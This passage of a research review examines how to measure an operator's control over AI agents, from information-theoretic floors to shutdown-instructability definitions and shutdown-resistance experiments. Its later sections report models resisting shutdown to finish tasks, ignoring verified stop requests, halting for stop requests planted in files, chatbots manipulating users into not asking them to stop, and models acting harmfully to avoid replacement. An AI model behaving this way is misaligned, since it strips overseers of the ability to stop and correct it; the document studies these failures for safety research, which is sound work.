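| Works or jams | 0.9 | 90% | 0.53 |
| The same with connections swapped | 0.9 | 0% | 0 |
| Robot that obeys 90% of the time | 0.53 | 90% | 0.53 |
| Robot that reverses 90% of the time | 0.53 | 10% | 0 |

The floor is the same for the jamming interface and the obedient robot because it depends only on the rate of attainment. It does not reflect the fact that jams are easy to recognise as failures, whereas the robot's errors look like successes for the other goal.

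Swapping works because mutual information depends on how distinguishable the results of different goals are, not on which result belongs to which goal. Suppose a perfectly reliable interface matches each of four goals to a different one of four outcomes. There are 24 ways to match them, and goal revelation is 2 bits in every case. Only one gives everybody what they want, and nine give nobody what they want, so no function of goal revelation can guarantee any attainment. The same is true of any other measure that doesn't change when the goals are relabeled.

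In 2022, Reddy and colleagues had made the same observation about a single step, using the example of a keyboard with shuffled keys. Their remedy assumes that a confusing interface leads to erratic commands, an assumption that measuring attainment directly doesn't require.

But people can often learn to use a scrambled interface. When the mouse in Reddy and colleagues' experiment moved the cursor in the opposite direction, one participant "imagined just doing the opposite" of the usual movement. Participants generally got better at using a fixed rotation within ten attempts, but took longer to learn random rotations. The counterexample holds people's behaviour fixed, so an attainment of 0 applies to an operator who has not yet noticed the swap or has no second chance. Such a result matters most when a single wrong action does lasting harm.

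### How often do the measures disagree?

Since both counterexamples use environments built to separate the measures, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated random ones. They generated 1,000 environments with 50 states each, or 50,000 states in all. In each state, a person chooses one of eight actions, which leads to one of five outcomes. Every outcome is a possible goal. The program drew the probabilities at random, and the simulated person always chose the action most likely to bring about their goal. The averages were:

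| Quantity | Average (bits) |
|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.585 |
| Goal revelation | 0.497 |
| Floor from attainment | 0.274 |

Individual power averaged 1.228 bits, more than twice the empowerment. The inequalities held in every state, as they must if the proof and the program are correct. With five goals, goal revelation could have been at most 2.32 bits. Random outcomes (ambiguity) accounted for 1.69 bits of the shortfall from that maximum, and goals that shared the same best action (aliasing) accounted for 0.14 bits.

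Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of the environments, and goal revelation and the floor did so in 41.8%. Two random picks from 50 states would match only 2% of the time, so both rates are far above chance, though Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe this as close to a coin flip. The disagreements were mostly small. On average, the state with the highest goal revelation was at the 98.3rd percentile for empowerment, and the state with the highest floor was at the 96.4th percentile for goal revelation. Judging by the rank correlations, empowerment and goal revelation put about 88% of pairs of states in the same order, and empowerment and the floor about 79%. Agreement fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew.

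So capacity was a fairly good guide to attainment in these environments, but the environments excluded the causes of both counterexamples. Every outcome was something a person might want, and the person always knew which action suited which goal. Real interfaces can have many outcomes that nobody wants and commands that people misunderstand. The simulation doesn't measure how common either problem is.

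### A floor from interaction logs

The floor based on individual power requires knowing what would happen if people pursued goals they may not have, which no log of ordinary use can show. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive another floor, which uses only two averages:

- the efficacy $\bar P$, which is the share of sessions in which people attained the goal they were pursuing;
- the specificity $\bar K$, which is the average number of goals on the list that a session satisfied, whether or not anyone wanted them.

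If the list has $N$ goals, a goal picked at random has a probability of $\bar K/N$ of being satisfied by chance. The floor compares the two rates:

$$\mathrm{Rev}(s) \ge \bar P \log_2 \frac{\bar P}{\bar K/N} + (1-\bar P)\log_2\frac{1-\bar P}{1-\bar K/N}.$$

Goal revelation measures how much the real pairs of session and goal differ from pairs that match the same sessions with goals drawn at random. Each pair can be reduced to a yes or no, according to whether the session satisfied the goal. The share of yeses is $\bar P$ for the real pairs and $\bar K/N$ for the random ones. Discarding detail can't make the two sets of pairs more different, so the difference between the two rates, measured the same way, is a lower bound on goal revelation. This holds even if a session can satisfy several goals at once.

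For example, suppose a household robot can do eight tasks. People get the task they wanted in 90% of sessions, and the robot completes an average of 1.2 tasks per session. A random task then has a 15% chance of completion, and the floor is 2.02 bits out of a possible 3. After a software update, people still get the task they wanted in 90% of sessions, but the robot now completes an average of four tasks per session. The floor falls to 0.53 bits because the robot would have done many of those tasks without being asked.

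If the robot did all eight tasks every time and ignored everybody, satisfaction would be 100% and the floor would be 0, while each person's individual power would be 3 bits, the maximum for eight goals. So when goals can be satisfied together, achieving them does not prove that a person controls the robot.

This floor doesn't distinguish obedience from reversal either. For the robot that reverses its instructions 90% of the time, $\bar P$ is 0.1 and $\bar K/N$ is 0.5, so the formula gives 0.53 bits, the same as for the obedient robot. Telling the two apart requires a separate check that people do better than chance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point this out, and they intend the floor for monitoring deployed systems, not as a target for training them.

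Both averages are easy to estimate from enough data. A thousand sessions would be enough to estimate an efficacy of 90% to within about 2 percentage points. Collecting the right data is harder. Someone has to divide the log into sessions in which each person has a single goal, list the goals, and record which of them each session satisfied, though a program can do the recording for goals that follow simple patterns. The log must also include each person's goal, which usually means asking them, since an instruction may not express what they want.

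The formula holds only if people pursue all the goals equally often. Otherwise, each goal has to be weighted in the chance rate by how often people pursue it. Even then, the log contains only the requests that people still make. If they learn that a robot never makes tea, they will stop requesting it, and the failures will disappear from the data. The average can also hide a rare request that always fails, such as an order to stop.

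### When the operator can act only through the agent

The theorem covers people who can act on the world themselves as well as through a robot. Someone who walks to the kitchen and takes an apple has attained a goal, but that isn't evidence that they control a robot. The results are more informative about control when the operator can only give instructions, like the users in Reddy and colleagues' study, who rely on an interface to act for them.

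If $u$ is the instruction and $\pi_r(a \mid s,u)$ is the probability that the robot responds with action $a$, the operator faces the channel

$$p(s' \mid s,u) = \sum_a \pi_r(a \mid s,u)\; p(s' \mid s,a).$$

The chain still applies, because its proof requires only that the goal affect events through the person's actions, and giving an instruction is an action. The operator can now attain a goal only if the instruction carries enough information, the robot responds suitably and the robot's action works. How often the operator attains a goal doesn't show which condition failed. A robot that always obeys but drops one apple in ten has the same effect on the operator's power as one that ignores one request in ten and does nothing.

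The recorded events should not include the instructions. Otherwise an observer could learn the goal by reading them, and goal revelation would be at its maximum even if the robot were switched off. This is hard to avoid when a robot remembers earlier instructions, because its memory is part of the state, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume that the human, the robot and the observer can all see the whole state. They note that partial observability would change both how attainment is calculated and the guessing argument behind the floor.

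### Goals, human models and proofs

Every quantity that involves goals depends on which goals are on the list. Suppose a robot can fetch apples but not oranges. If the list is "apple" and "orange", a person's individual power is 0 bits. If the list names eight varieties of apple and the robot can fetch each one, it is 3 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this kind of distortion and suggest making every possible state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to choose the list. But in the hall with the switches, each setting of the board would then count as a goal. A person can reach 64 settings in three steps, so the useless board would again score higher than the doors, with 6 bits of individual power (ignoring the discount for delay) compared with 2.32.

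Calculating individual power also requires a model of how people would pursue each goal. If the model assumes that operators adapt instantly, the reversing robot scores as well as the obedient one. If it assumes that they never adapt, the reversing robot's score is too low for anyone who has worked out the reversal. The floor applies to real people only as far as the model is accurate.

Another assumption is that people's goals are fixed before the robot acts. The blog post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that human goals are under-determined and open to manipulation, and that it is hard to draw a principled line between counsel and manipulation. For example, a robot might choose at random between fetching an apple and an orange, then talk its user into wanting whichever it chose. Every user would get what they wanted, and the formula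 for logs would give a full bit, although the influence ran entirely from the robot to the user.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' paper is a preprint. According to its statement on the use of AI, Anthropic's language model Claude derived the mathematics, drafted the text and wrote the code, while one of the researchers directed and revised the work. Fresh instances of Claude and Google's Gemini then looked for errors. The researchers take full responsibility for the result. The central claims are fairly easy to check independently, since the proof of the chain combines well-known theorems by Fano and Massey, and both counterexamples involve little more than counting. The simulation results are harder to verify by hand, but the researchers have published the code.

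## Does a high figure mean that the agent can be stopped?

This hypothetical example is not from the literature. An agent understands 1,024 commands, one of which is "stop". It always carries out the other 1,023, but it treats "stop" as "carry on". It has 1,023 distinguishable responses, none of them random, so its capacity is $\log_2 1{,}023 \approx 9.9986$ bits. A perfectly obedient agent would have 10 bits, only 0.0014 more. A machine whose only control is a working on/off switch has 1 bit.

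The agent would lose the same 0.0014 bits if it stopped on command but confused "play the song" with "play the song a little louder". Capacity depends on how many commands have distinguishable effects, and what is at stake in each command plays no part in the calculation. The more an agent can do, the less the figure reflects the loss of "stop":

| Commands, including "stop" | All obeyed (bits) | All but "stop" obeyed (bits) | Difference (bits) |
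|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.58 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 5 | 4.95 | 0.05 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 9.9986 | 0.0014 |

Small random errors can reduce capacity by more than the 0.0014 bits lost when an agent never stops. Suppose another agent carries out each command, including "stop", 99.9% of the time, and otherwise does one of the other 1,023 things at random. Its capacity is 9.979 bits, so it ranks below the agent that never stops. A difference of 0.0014 bits would also be hard to detect. The estimator that Song and colleagues built for language-model agents had a typical error of 0.05 bits in a simple maze, about 35 times as large.

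Adding people's goals to the measure doesn't help by itself. If "the agent has stopped" is one of 1,024 goals and the operator can attain every goal except that one, individual power is again $\log_2 1{,}023$.

A tester can instead measure "stop" on its own, as a channel with two inputs, "stop" and "carry on". The agent in the example then scores 0 bits and the machine with the switch scores 1. But this figure doesn't show which kind of error the agent makes. An agent that ignores one stop command in ten but never stops without one scores 0.76 bits, and so does an agent that always stops on command but also halts one time in ten when it should carry on. Ignoring a stop command could be fatal, while halting for no reason is usually a nuisance, so a tester has to report the two error rates separately.

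### One chance to stop

Shannon's capacity is a limit for long coded messages, but an operator in an emergency sends a single word that must work at once. The robot that obeys 90% of its instructions will ignore a single "stop" one time in ten. Saying it three times reduces the chance of failure to one in a thousand, provided that the failures are independent and there is time to repeat the instruction before the robot reaches the staircase. If the robot's microphone has broken, or the agent puts finishing its task first, repeating the instruction doesn't help.

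Shannon's *The Zero Error Capacity of a Noisy Channel* (1956) defined a stricter quantity, zero-error capacity, which is the upper limit on the rate at which a sender can transmit information with no probability of error. If a robot sometimes errs on each of its two instructions, however rarely, its zero-error capacity is 0, because any sequence of turns could follow any sequence of instructions and no code can rule out a mistake. If it errs once in a million times, its ordinary capacity is still almost 1 bit.

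Zero-error capacity also allows the sender to use long codes. Suppose a dial has five positions in a circle, and each position may register as itself or as the next one clockwise. A single setting can carry only two messages without confusion, because any three positions include two neighbours. Two settings in a row can carry five messages, one more than the four available from using two positions each time. If the positions are numbered 0 to 4, five pairs that work are 0–0, 1–2, 2–4, 3–1 and 4–3. The zero-error capacity is therefore about 1.16 bits per setting rather than 1, but an operator who needs the machine to stop after the first setting can't use the extra 0.16.

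The stricter definition does not solve the problem in the example of the 1,024 commands either. That agent makes no random errors, so its zero-error capacity is also 9.9986 bits.

### Corrections that arrive too late

Control engineers have studied what a link must provide when errors grow while the controller waits. Sahai and Mitter, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* (2006), consider a system whose error $X_t$ follows

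$$X_{t+1} = \lambda X_t + U_t + W_t.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the factor by which the error grows at each step, $U_t$ is the controller's correction, and $W_t$ is a small outside disturbance. An observer sees the error and reports it to the controller over an unreliable link.

Suppose that the error doubles at each step ($\lambda = 2$), and that the link loses 30% of its packets but puts no limit on their size. One packet can then contain the error to any number of decimal places, so the Shannon capacity is infinite. The best the controller can do is to cancel the error whenever a packet arrives. After $k$ losses in a row, the error is about $2^k$ times the size of a disturbance and its square is about $4^k$ times as large. The chance of such a run is $0.3^k$, so it contributes about $(4 \times 0.3)^k = 1.2^k$ to the average squared error:

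| Losses in a row | Chance | Squared error | Chance × squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 in 10 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1 in 412 | 1,024 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1 in 169,000 | 1 million | 6.2 |
| 20 | 1 in 29 billion | 1.1 trillion | 38 |

Long runs of lost packets are rare, but the squared error grows faster than their probability falls, so the mean-square error increases without limit. If the link lost only 20% of its packets, the mean-square error would stay bounded, because 4 × 0.2 is less than 1. Even with 30% losses, the average size of the error (without squaring) stays bounded, because 2 × 0.3 is less than 1. Whether the link is good enough depends on how heavily the operator weighs large errors.

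Sahai and Mitter's own example, with the same result, uses an error that grows by half at each step and a link that has infinite capacity but loses half its packets. They contrast this link with one that carries only one bit per step but never fails. That bit reports whether the error is positive or negative, and the controller pushes the error by 1.5 in the opposite direction. If the disturbance is never larger than 0.5, an error that starts between −2 and 2 always stays in that range.

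To describe what the controller needs, Sahai and Mitter define anytime capacity. New bits reach the sender at a steady rate, and the receiver keeps revising its estimates of all the earlier ones. The link has anytime reliability $\alpha$ if the probability that any bit more than $d$ steps old is still wrong is at most

$$K\,2^{-\alpha d}$$

for some constant $K$. The same code has to work for every delay, because the receiver may need an answer at any time. The anytime capacity $C_{\text{any}}(\alpha)$ is the upper limit of the rates at which this is possible, and it lies between the zero-error capacity and the Shannon capacity. Keeping the average of $|X_t|^\eta$ bounded requires

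$$C_{\text{any}}(\eta \log_2 \lambda) \ge \log_2 \lambda,$$

on the assumption that the sender can see what arrived. For an error that doubles and a bounded mean square ($\eta = 2$), the link must carry at least 1 bit per step, and the chance that a mistake remains uncorrected must fall at least fourfold with each further step. When 30% of packets go missing, the chance that nothing has arrived falls only 3.3-fold.

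A person who only watches the system has an easier task than one who must control it. Suppose a separate controller already keeps the system's error within bounds, and a watcher tracks that error over a link that loses half its packets. If the watcher guesses zero whenever a packet is missing, the mean-square error of the watcher's estimates is at most half the mean square of the system's error. Each lost packet spoils only one of the watcher's estimates, but when a packet is lost on its way to the controller, the system's next error grows. A link that is good enough for monitoring an agent may therefore not be good enough for correcting it.

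Similar arithmetic applies to a stop command. Suppose the damage from a runaway agent doubles every minute, and the operator tries to stop it once a minute. If each attempt has an independent 60% chance of failure, the expected damage has no finite limit, because 2 × 0.6 is more than 1. If the chance of failure is 40%, the expected damage is finite. The stop channels in these two cases have capacities of 0.25 and 0.41 bits respectively (assuming that the agent never stops without a command), but the capacities alone don't show where between them control is lost. Real damage doesn't double for ever, but an operator still has to know how fast it grows to judge whether a stop command is reliable enough.

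### States in which stopping matters

Conditional mutual information is an average over states, so it can be high even if the operator can't stop the agent in a rare state where stopping matters. An agent might obey "stop" perfectly except while it is deleting a database, which takes 0.1% of its working time. Its average would be 0.999 bits. A thousand checks at random moments would have a 37% chance of missing the deletion.

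Such cases are probably common, since operators seldom need to interrupt an agent that is doing routine work well. The lowest figure over all states would expose the fault, because the information is 0 during the deletion. But to calculate it, a tester has to know which states to try, and the dangerous ones may be impractical to create on purpose.

A measurement also describes the link only as it was at the time of the test. An agent that can act on the link may change it afterwards, as in Turner's room, where the AI could switch off the correction terminal. Whether it would do so depends on its preferences. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. Under the theorem, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if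 nobody presses the button will reliably choose to prevent a press.

The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about the results of any interference with the button, not about whether the interference happened. Thorstad notes that some natural solutions involve rejecting this assumption. He also distinguishes unconditional preferences from conditional ones. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but drops it when asked. An agent whose preferences depend on requests in this way could want to keep working and still stop when told.

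An agent can also leave the stop button intact but make it useless. For example, it could hand its work to other agents that don't respond to the operator. The operator would still have a full bit of control over the original agent, which stops on command while the work continues. To catch this, a tester would have to count everything the agent has started as part of the output.

### Shutdown instructability

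*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) takes a more direct approach by defining what it means for shutdown to protect a person. In its model, the agent first makes a decision that may influence the human. The human then requests shutdown ($H=0$) or doesn't, and the agent decides how to respond. The system either shuts down ($S=0$) or continues, and it counts as shut down only if every agent it created has shut down too. The outcome has a value $U$ for the human, where 0 is neutral.

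Their running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time that people spend talking to it. It could shape the conversation so that nobody asks it to stop, or open a new chat window after somebody does. An agent is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience.** It shuts down whenever the human requests it, or $P(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1$.
- **Vigilance.** It ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever continuing would be worse for them than shutting down, judged by the information they have.
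- **Caution.** Shutting it down would not leave the human worse off than the neutral level on average, or $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \ge 0$.

The "do" in the first condition means that someone sets the request by intervention, as in an experiment. The agent must therefore obey even requests that its user would never make in practice. Carey and Everitt also define a weaker version that covers only the requests the user actually makes. An agent can satisfy this version if nobody ever asks it to stop.

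To see why all three conditions are necessary, suppose that talking to a chatbot is worth 1 to half of its users and −2 to the rest, and that shutdown is normally worth 0. The numbers are illustrative:

| What the chatbot does | Average value to users | Stop requests refused | Capacity of the stop channel (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves users to decide, and obeys | 0.5 | None | 1 |
| Ignores requests | −0.5 | All | 0 |
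| Persuades users never to ask, but would obey | −0.5 | None | 1 |
| Makes itself so indispensable that shutdown is worth −3, but would obey | −0.5 | None | 1 |

In the bottom row, even the users who suffer from the conversation would lose more by ending it, so they have good reason not to ask the chatbot to stop. This chatbot violates caution, and the one that talks people out of asking violates vigilance. Neither ever refuses a request, and both have a full bit of capacity.

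Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable agent never leaves the human worse off than the neutral level on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutdown, a vigilant human asks for shutdown and an obedient agent stops. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The average result is therefore at least as good as if the agent always shut down, and for a cautious agent that is no worse than neutral.

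They also connect obedience and vigilance with non-obstruction, Turner's idea that an AI should not make people less able to achieve their goals. In their version, the person's values and behaviour change, and the agent passes if the person still does at least as well as they would if the agent were shut down. An agent passes for every change that leaves the person's vigilance intact if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. The agent doesn't have to be cautious, so an indispensable agent can pass.

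An agent that stops at the right times only because it guesses correctly can fail the same test. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user says, yet still shuts down whenever that is better for the user. If the user came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot would give them the worst outcome every time.

A high capacity is neither necessary nor sufficient for shutdown instructability. The agent that obeys 1,023 of its 1,024 commands has a capacity of almost 10 bits but isn't obedient, so it fails one of the three conditions. A machine that is permanently off, and harms nobody by being off, meets all three conditions, yet its capacity is 0 because no command makes any difference to it.

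Instructability depends on the human as well as the agent, because it requires the human to be vigilant. The same agent may be instructable with an attentive operator but not with one who has stopped reading its reports. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports exercises in which models undermined human oversight as much because the evaluators became inattentive and trusting as because the models were skilful. An operator can always be vigilant by requesting shutdown every time, but that would make the agent useless. Better information about what the agent will do lets the operator be vigilant with fewer interruptions.

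The definition permits some manipulation. In an example by Carey and Everitt, an agent cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. If the cure outweighs the harm, a vigilant human does not have to ask it to stop.

The standard is also hard to verify. Obedience and vigilance must hold with probability 1, which no finite number of trials can establish. Vigilance and caution depend on what is good for the human, and a designer who could write that down would have much less need for a stop command. "Shut down" can also be hard to define. Cutting the power to a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and Carey and Everitt suggest that such a system should instead hand control back responsibly.

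### Palisade's shutdown tests

Researchers have tested obedience more than the other two conditions. The best-known experiments are by Palisade Research, an American group that reported its first results in 2025. In a fuller version from 2026, which Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

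Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When they were instructed to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when it was told that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. The rate fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

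The position of the instruction mattered as well as its wording. Developers usually put their most important rules in the system prompt, the text a model receives before the conversation starts. *The Law of Stop* reports that when Schlatter and colleagues moved the instruction to allow shutdown from the user's message into the system prompt, models became more likely to resist. An operator who moved the rule there to give it more authority would have made it less effective.

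### Do ambiguous instructions explain the resistance?

Members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the models were confused about what their users wanted. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, built a similar test and ran it 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro with each set of instructions:

| Instructions | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
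| Complete the maths problems | 7% |
| The same, with advance warning to comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| The same, stating that shutdown takes precedence and how to allow it | 100% |
| The same, adding that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |

The 7% isn't comparable with Palisade's results, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model complied after a brief look around. With the two clearest sets of instructions, o3 and o4-mini also never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 trials. All three models complied every time when the shutdown request came after they had finished the maths.

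The written reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro supports this explanation. In 33% of the failures under the original instructions, the reasoning included speculation that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. There were fewer failures after an advance warning, but 89% of them included this speculation. One of the researchers compares this to an escape room where a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game, and a player might well assume that the real puzzle is to get the key anyway.

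One reader replied that the advance warning wasn't very ambiguous. If you were taking a maths quiz and had been told to let anyone who asked take your pen, you would hardly hide it. Another reader objected that wanting to finish the task is itself the problem, since almost any goal gives a model the same reason to resist. Explicit instructions may outweigh that reason in one test, but developers can't anticipate every situation in which it will arise.

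The researchers responded that it matters where the goal comes from. An operator can add a rule that takes precedence over a goal in the model's instructions, but a model that acquired its own goal in training might not accept such a rule. The researchers don't rule out a mild preference for survival or claim that their wording would work in other settings. Palisade's own clarified instructions worked less well than theirs, even in the researchers' version of the test.

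Other evidence suggests that ambiguity may not be the whole explanation. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* reports that, in Palisade's later experiments, models resisted more often when told that they would never run again. Another commenter cites an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which most models took harmful action to avoid replacement, even though they had no explicit goal and the replacement had the same goals.

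Thorstad, who doubts that such tests support fears of an existential catastrophe, adds that the maths problems involved no serious harm, that this was one study of one task, and that most of the resistance to clear instructions came from Grok 4. These are good reasons not to infer what a more dangerous agent would do. They matter less to an operator who wants to know whether today's agents stop, because an agent that misunderstands "stop" keeps running, as does one that is trying to survive.

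One wording of the instruction that works is enough to give a model a capacity of one full bit, but an operator who has not found that wording may get the 7% result. With 95% confidence, 1,000 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 0.3% for those exact instructions in that exact test.

### Stopping agents in the middle of real work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) is a newer study that covers many more situations. It cuts off a recording of an agent at work, inserts a shutdown request and tests what a model does next. It uses 50 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software), Terminal-Bench 2 (tasks that agents do by typing commands) and SWE-chat (recordings of developers working with coding agents). Seven models, six kinds of request and ten interruption points per task gave 63,000 trials.

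Each request carried a digital signature that the model could check to tell its operator from an impostor. Every model failed to comply at least once, with failures in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

These averages over states conceal large differences. On SWE-chat, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 18.2% of plain requests to stop, and Kimi K3 failed to comply with 7.4% of requests that cited an emergency elsewhere. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's failure rate fell from 21.6% near the start of a task to 2.9% near the end. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 1.6% to 6.1%. A tester who interrupted both models only near the end would conclude that DeepSeek was harder to stop, and would miss Qwen's much higher failure rate near the start.

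Doubt about who sent the request explains some of the failures. On Terminal-Bench, 39% of non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious, though few of those models had checked the signature. But on SWE-chat, 61% of non-compliant responses came after the model had verified that the signature was genuine. Some of these models tried to finish or submit their work first. A warning that the budget was nearly used up could even make a model hurry to finish instead of stopping. Kimi responded to one such order to stop with "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

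In an earlier set of trials, models had no way to check who was asking. Biyani and colleagues also tried the opposite case, in which a stop request appeared inside a file or a search result that the agent read during its work. An agent should ignore such a request, because anyone might have put it there. The results on Terminal-Bench were:

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without signature check | Wrongly stopped for planted requests |
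|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the signature check, the models that stopped most reliably for their operator also tended to stop for strangers. Gemini would look like one of the safest models if we counted only ignored requests, but most people who could plant a file could halt it. Qwen never stopped for a planted request, but it also ignored almost half of the genuine ones. With the signature check, most models did much better on genuine requests. The evidence on planted requests is limited, because each model received only 32 and all used the same wording.

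The tests measure a model's first reaction rather than a completed shutdown. The two benchmarks gave the models recorded histories and ran none of their commands, so a reply of "terminate" counted as a success whether or not a real system would have stayed off. All the tasks involve software, and the models pursued only goals from their instructions.

Models may also behave better if they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average estimate was 95% or more for the two benchmarks and 79% for the developers' conversations from SWE-chat. A separate set of transcripts from real use averaged 81%, so the SWE-chat tests looked about as natural to the two models as genuine work. These estimates don't show whether the tested models recognised the tests.

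The trials begin when the request arrives, so they can't detect an agent that persuades its operator not to send one. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent would count as fully compliant. They propose future tests in which the agent can influence whether and when the request comes, which would measure vigilance as well as obedience.

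## What happens when a system is trained to keep the operator's influence high?

An operator can use a measure of influence to check an agent trained for another purpose. Developers can also reward the agent for raising its score on that measure, but this is riskier because training then favours any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour that gives the operator no useful control.

### The case for rewarding influence

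Most assistants try to work out what a person wants and then help them achieve it. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) show in *AvE* how this can fail. In their simulation, a person wants to reach one square of a grid, but heavy blocks are in the way. An assistant can move the blocks, and it guesses the goal from the person's steps. If it guesses wrong, it may put a block on the square the person wants. The person then waits beside the block and takes no further steps that would reveal the mistake, so both are stuck.

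An assistant rewarded for the person's influence doesn't have to guess the person's goal. It clears a path because the person can then reach more squares, and it has a reason not to block any square, since that would take an option away.

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, a forum post, extends this argument to very capable AI. Knowledge, wealth and influence help with almost any long-term goal, so an AI that gave people more of them would be useful whatever those people wanted. Developers would not have to specify human values in detail, which would help if those values change. The post also argues that an AI able to seek power for itself must be able to estimate its own influence, and could apply much the same calculation to people. This suggests that an altruistic AI is about as feasible as a selfish one. The argument doesn't show that training would produce an altruistic AI, and the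 post accepts that the two kinds would be hard to tell apart by what they say and do.

### Moving blocks and landing a spacecraft

To score a position on the grid, Du and colleagues' assistant sampled 1,000 possible futures and took the logarithm of the number of distinct states in which they ended, which is close to true empowerment in a deterministic world. They ran 100 trials with the person in the centre of the grid and a block on each side:

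| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two goals, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| Guesses between two goals, neither correct | 55% | 3.30 |
| Treats every square as a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Raises the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

Guessing is therefore better when the list of goals is short and correct. Raising empowerment is slower, but it doesn't depend on the list.

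Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander with two automatic copilots, for 50 games each. The copilots could change the player's commands but could not see the landing site. One copilot learned only from the results of the game, and the other also received a bonus for the player's empowerment. Players landed successfully in 17% of games with the first copilot and 33% with the second.

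Calculating empowerment would have been too slow for live play, so the bonus was the variance of the craft's final position over ten random continuations. This variance can differ greatly from capacity. For example, a control that sends a machine to either of two points 10 metres apart has a capacity of 1 bit and, if both points are used equally often, a variance of 25 square metres. A control that sends it to any of 16 points spaced 10 centimetres apart in a line has a capacity of 4 bits but, with the same equal use, a variance of only 0.21 square metres. Gusts of wind would also increase the variance without giving anyone more control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their substitute measure assumes similar noise everywhere.

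The copilot with the bonus learned to keep the craft stable. Players commented that they lost some control of the side thrusters as a result, though most could work with it. When asked whether they had sufficient control, they gave an average agreement of 4.7 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for the copilot without the bonus, but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. When the bonus was too large, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. A hovering craft can reach more places than a landed one, so rewarding open possibilities can work against landing, which is the purpose of the flight.

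### Rewarding the influence that people use

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, dropped the maximum from the definition of empowerment. Their assistant's reward is based on

$$I(A^h_t;\, S^+ \mid S_t = s),$$

where $A^h_t$ is the person's present action and $S^+$ is the state a random number of steps later. They call this effective empowerment. It measures the influence of people's actual behaviour, and a contrastive estimator can learn it from samples.

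They tested the assistant only with simulated people in Overcooked, a game in which players cook together. In a cramped kitchen, their assistant scored 91 on average, compared with 69 for one that acted at random, 39 for one that inferred the person's reward and 5 for Du and colleagues' method. Their assistant also scored highest in the other two kitchens, by smaller margins.

Without the maximum, the reward depends on the operator's habits again, so a robot could earn more reward by making the operator less predictable, without responding any better. Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant could also score well by restricting what it observes.

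### A coding assistant that leaves decisions to the programmer

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code. Such a model may write a long block that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues wanted the model to write the routine parts and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

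The method uses existing programs and needs no human ratings. It picks a point in a program and has a language model estimate the probability of the text that follows. The assistant then trains on the longest continuation whose probability is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the next four tokens have probabilities of 95%, 90%, 90% and 20%. The first three together have a probability of 77%, and all four have 15%, so the training example ends after the third token.

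In a study with 18 programmers, 14 (78%) preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.03. The programmers accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. When a language model played the programmer, success on hard coding problems was on average 192% higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, or almost three times as high.

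These gains are useful, but the training never measures what the programmer can bring about. It uses unpredictable text as a sign of an important choice, but how hard text is to predict doesn't always match how much it matters. A variable's name may be hard to predict and make no difference to the program, while a line that most people write without thinking may contain the one setting this programmer wanted to change.

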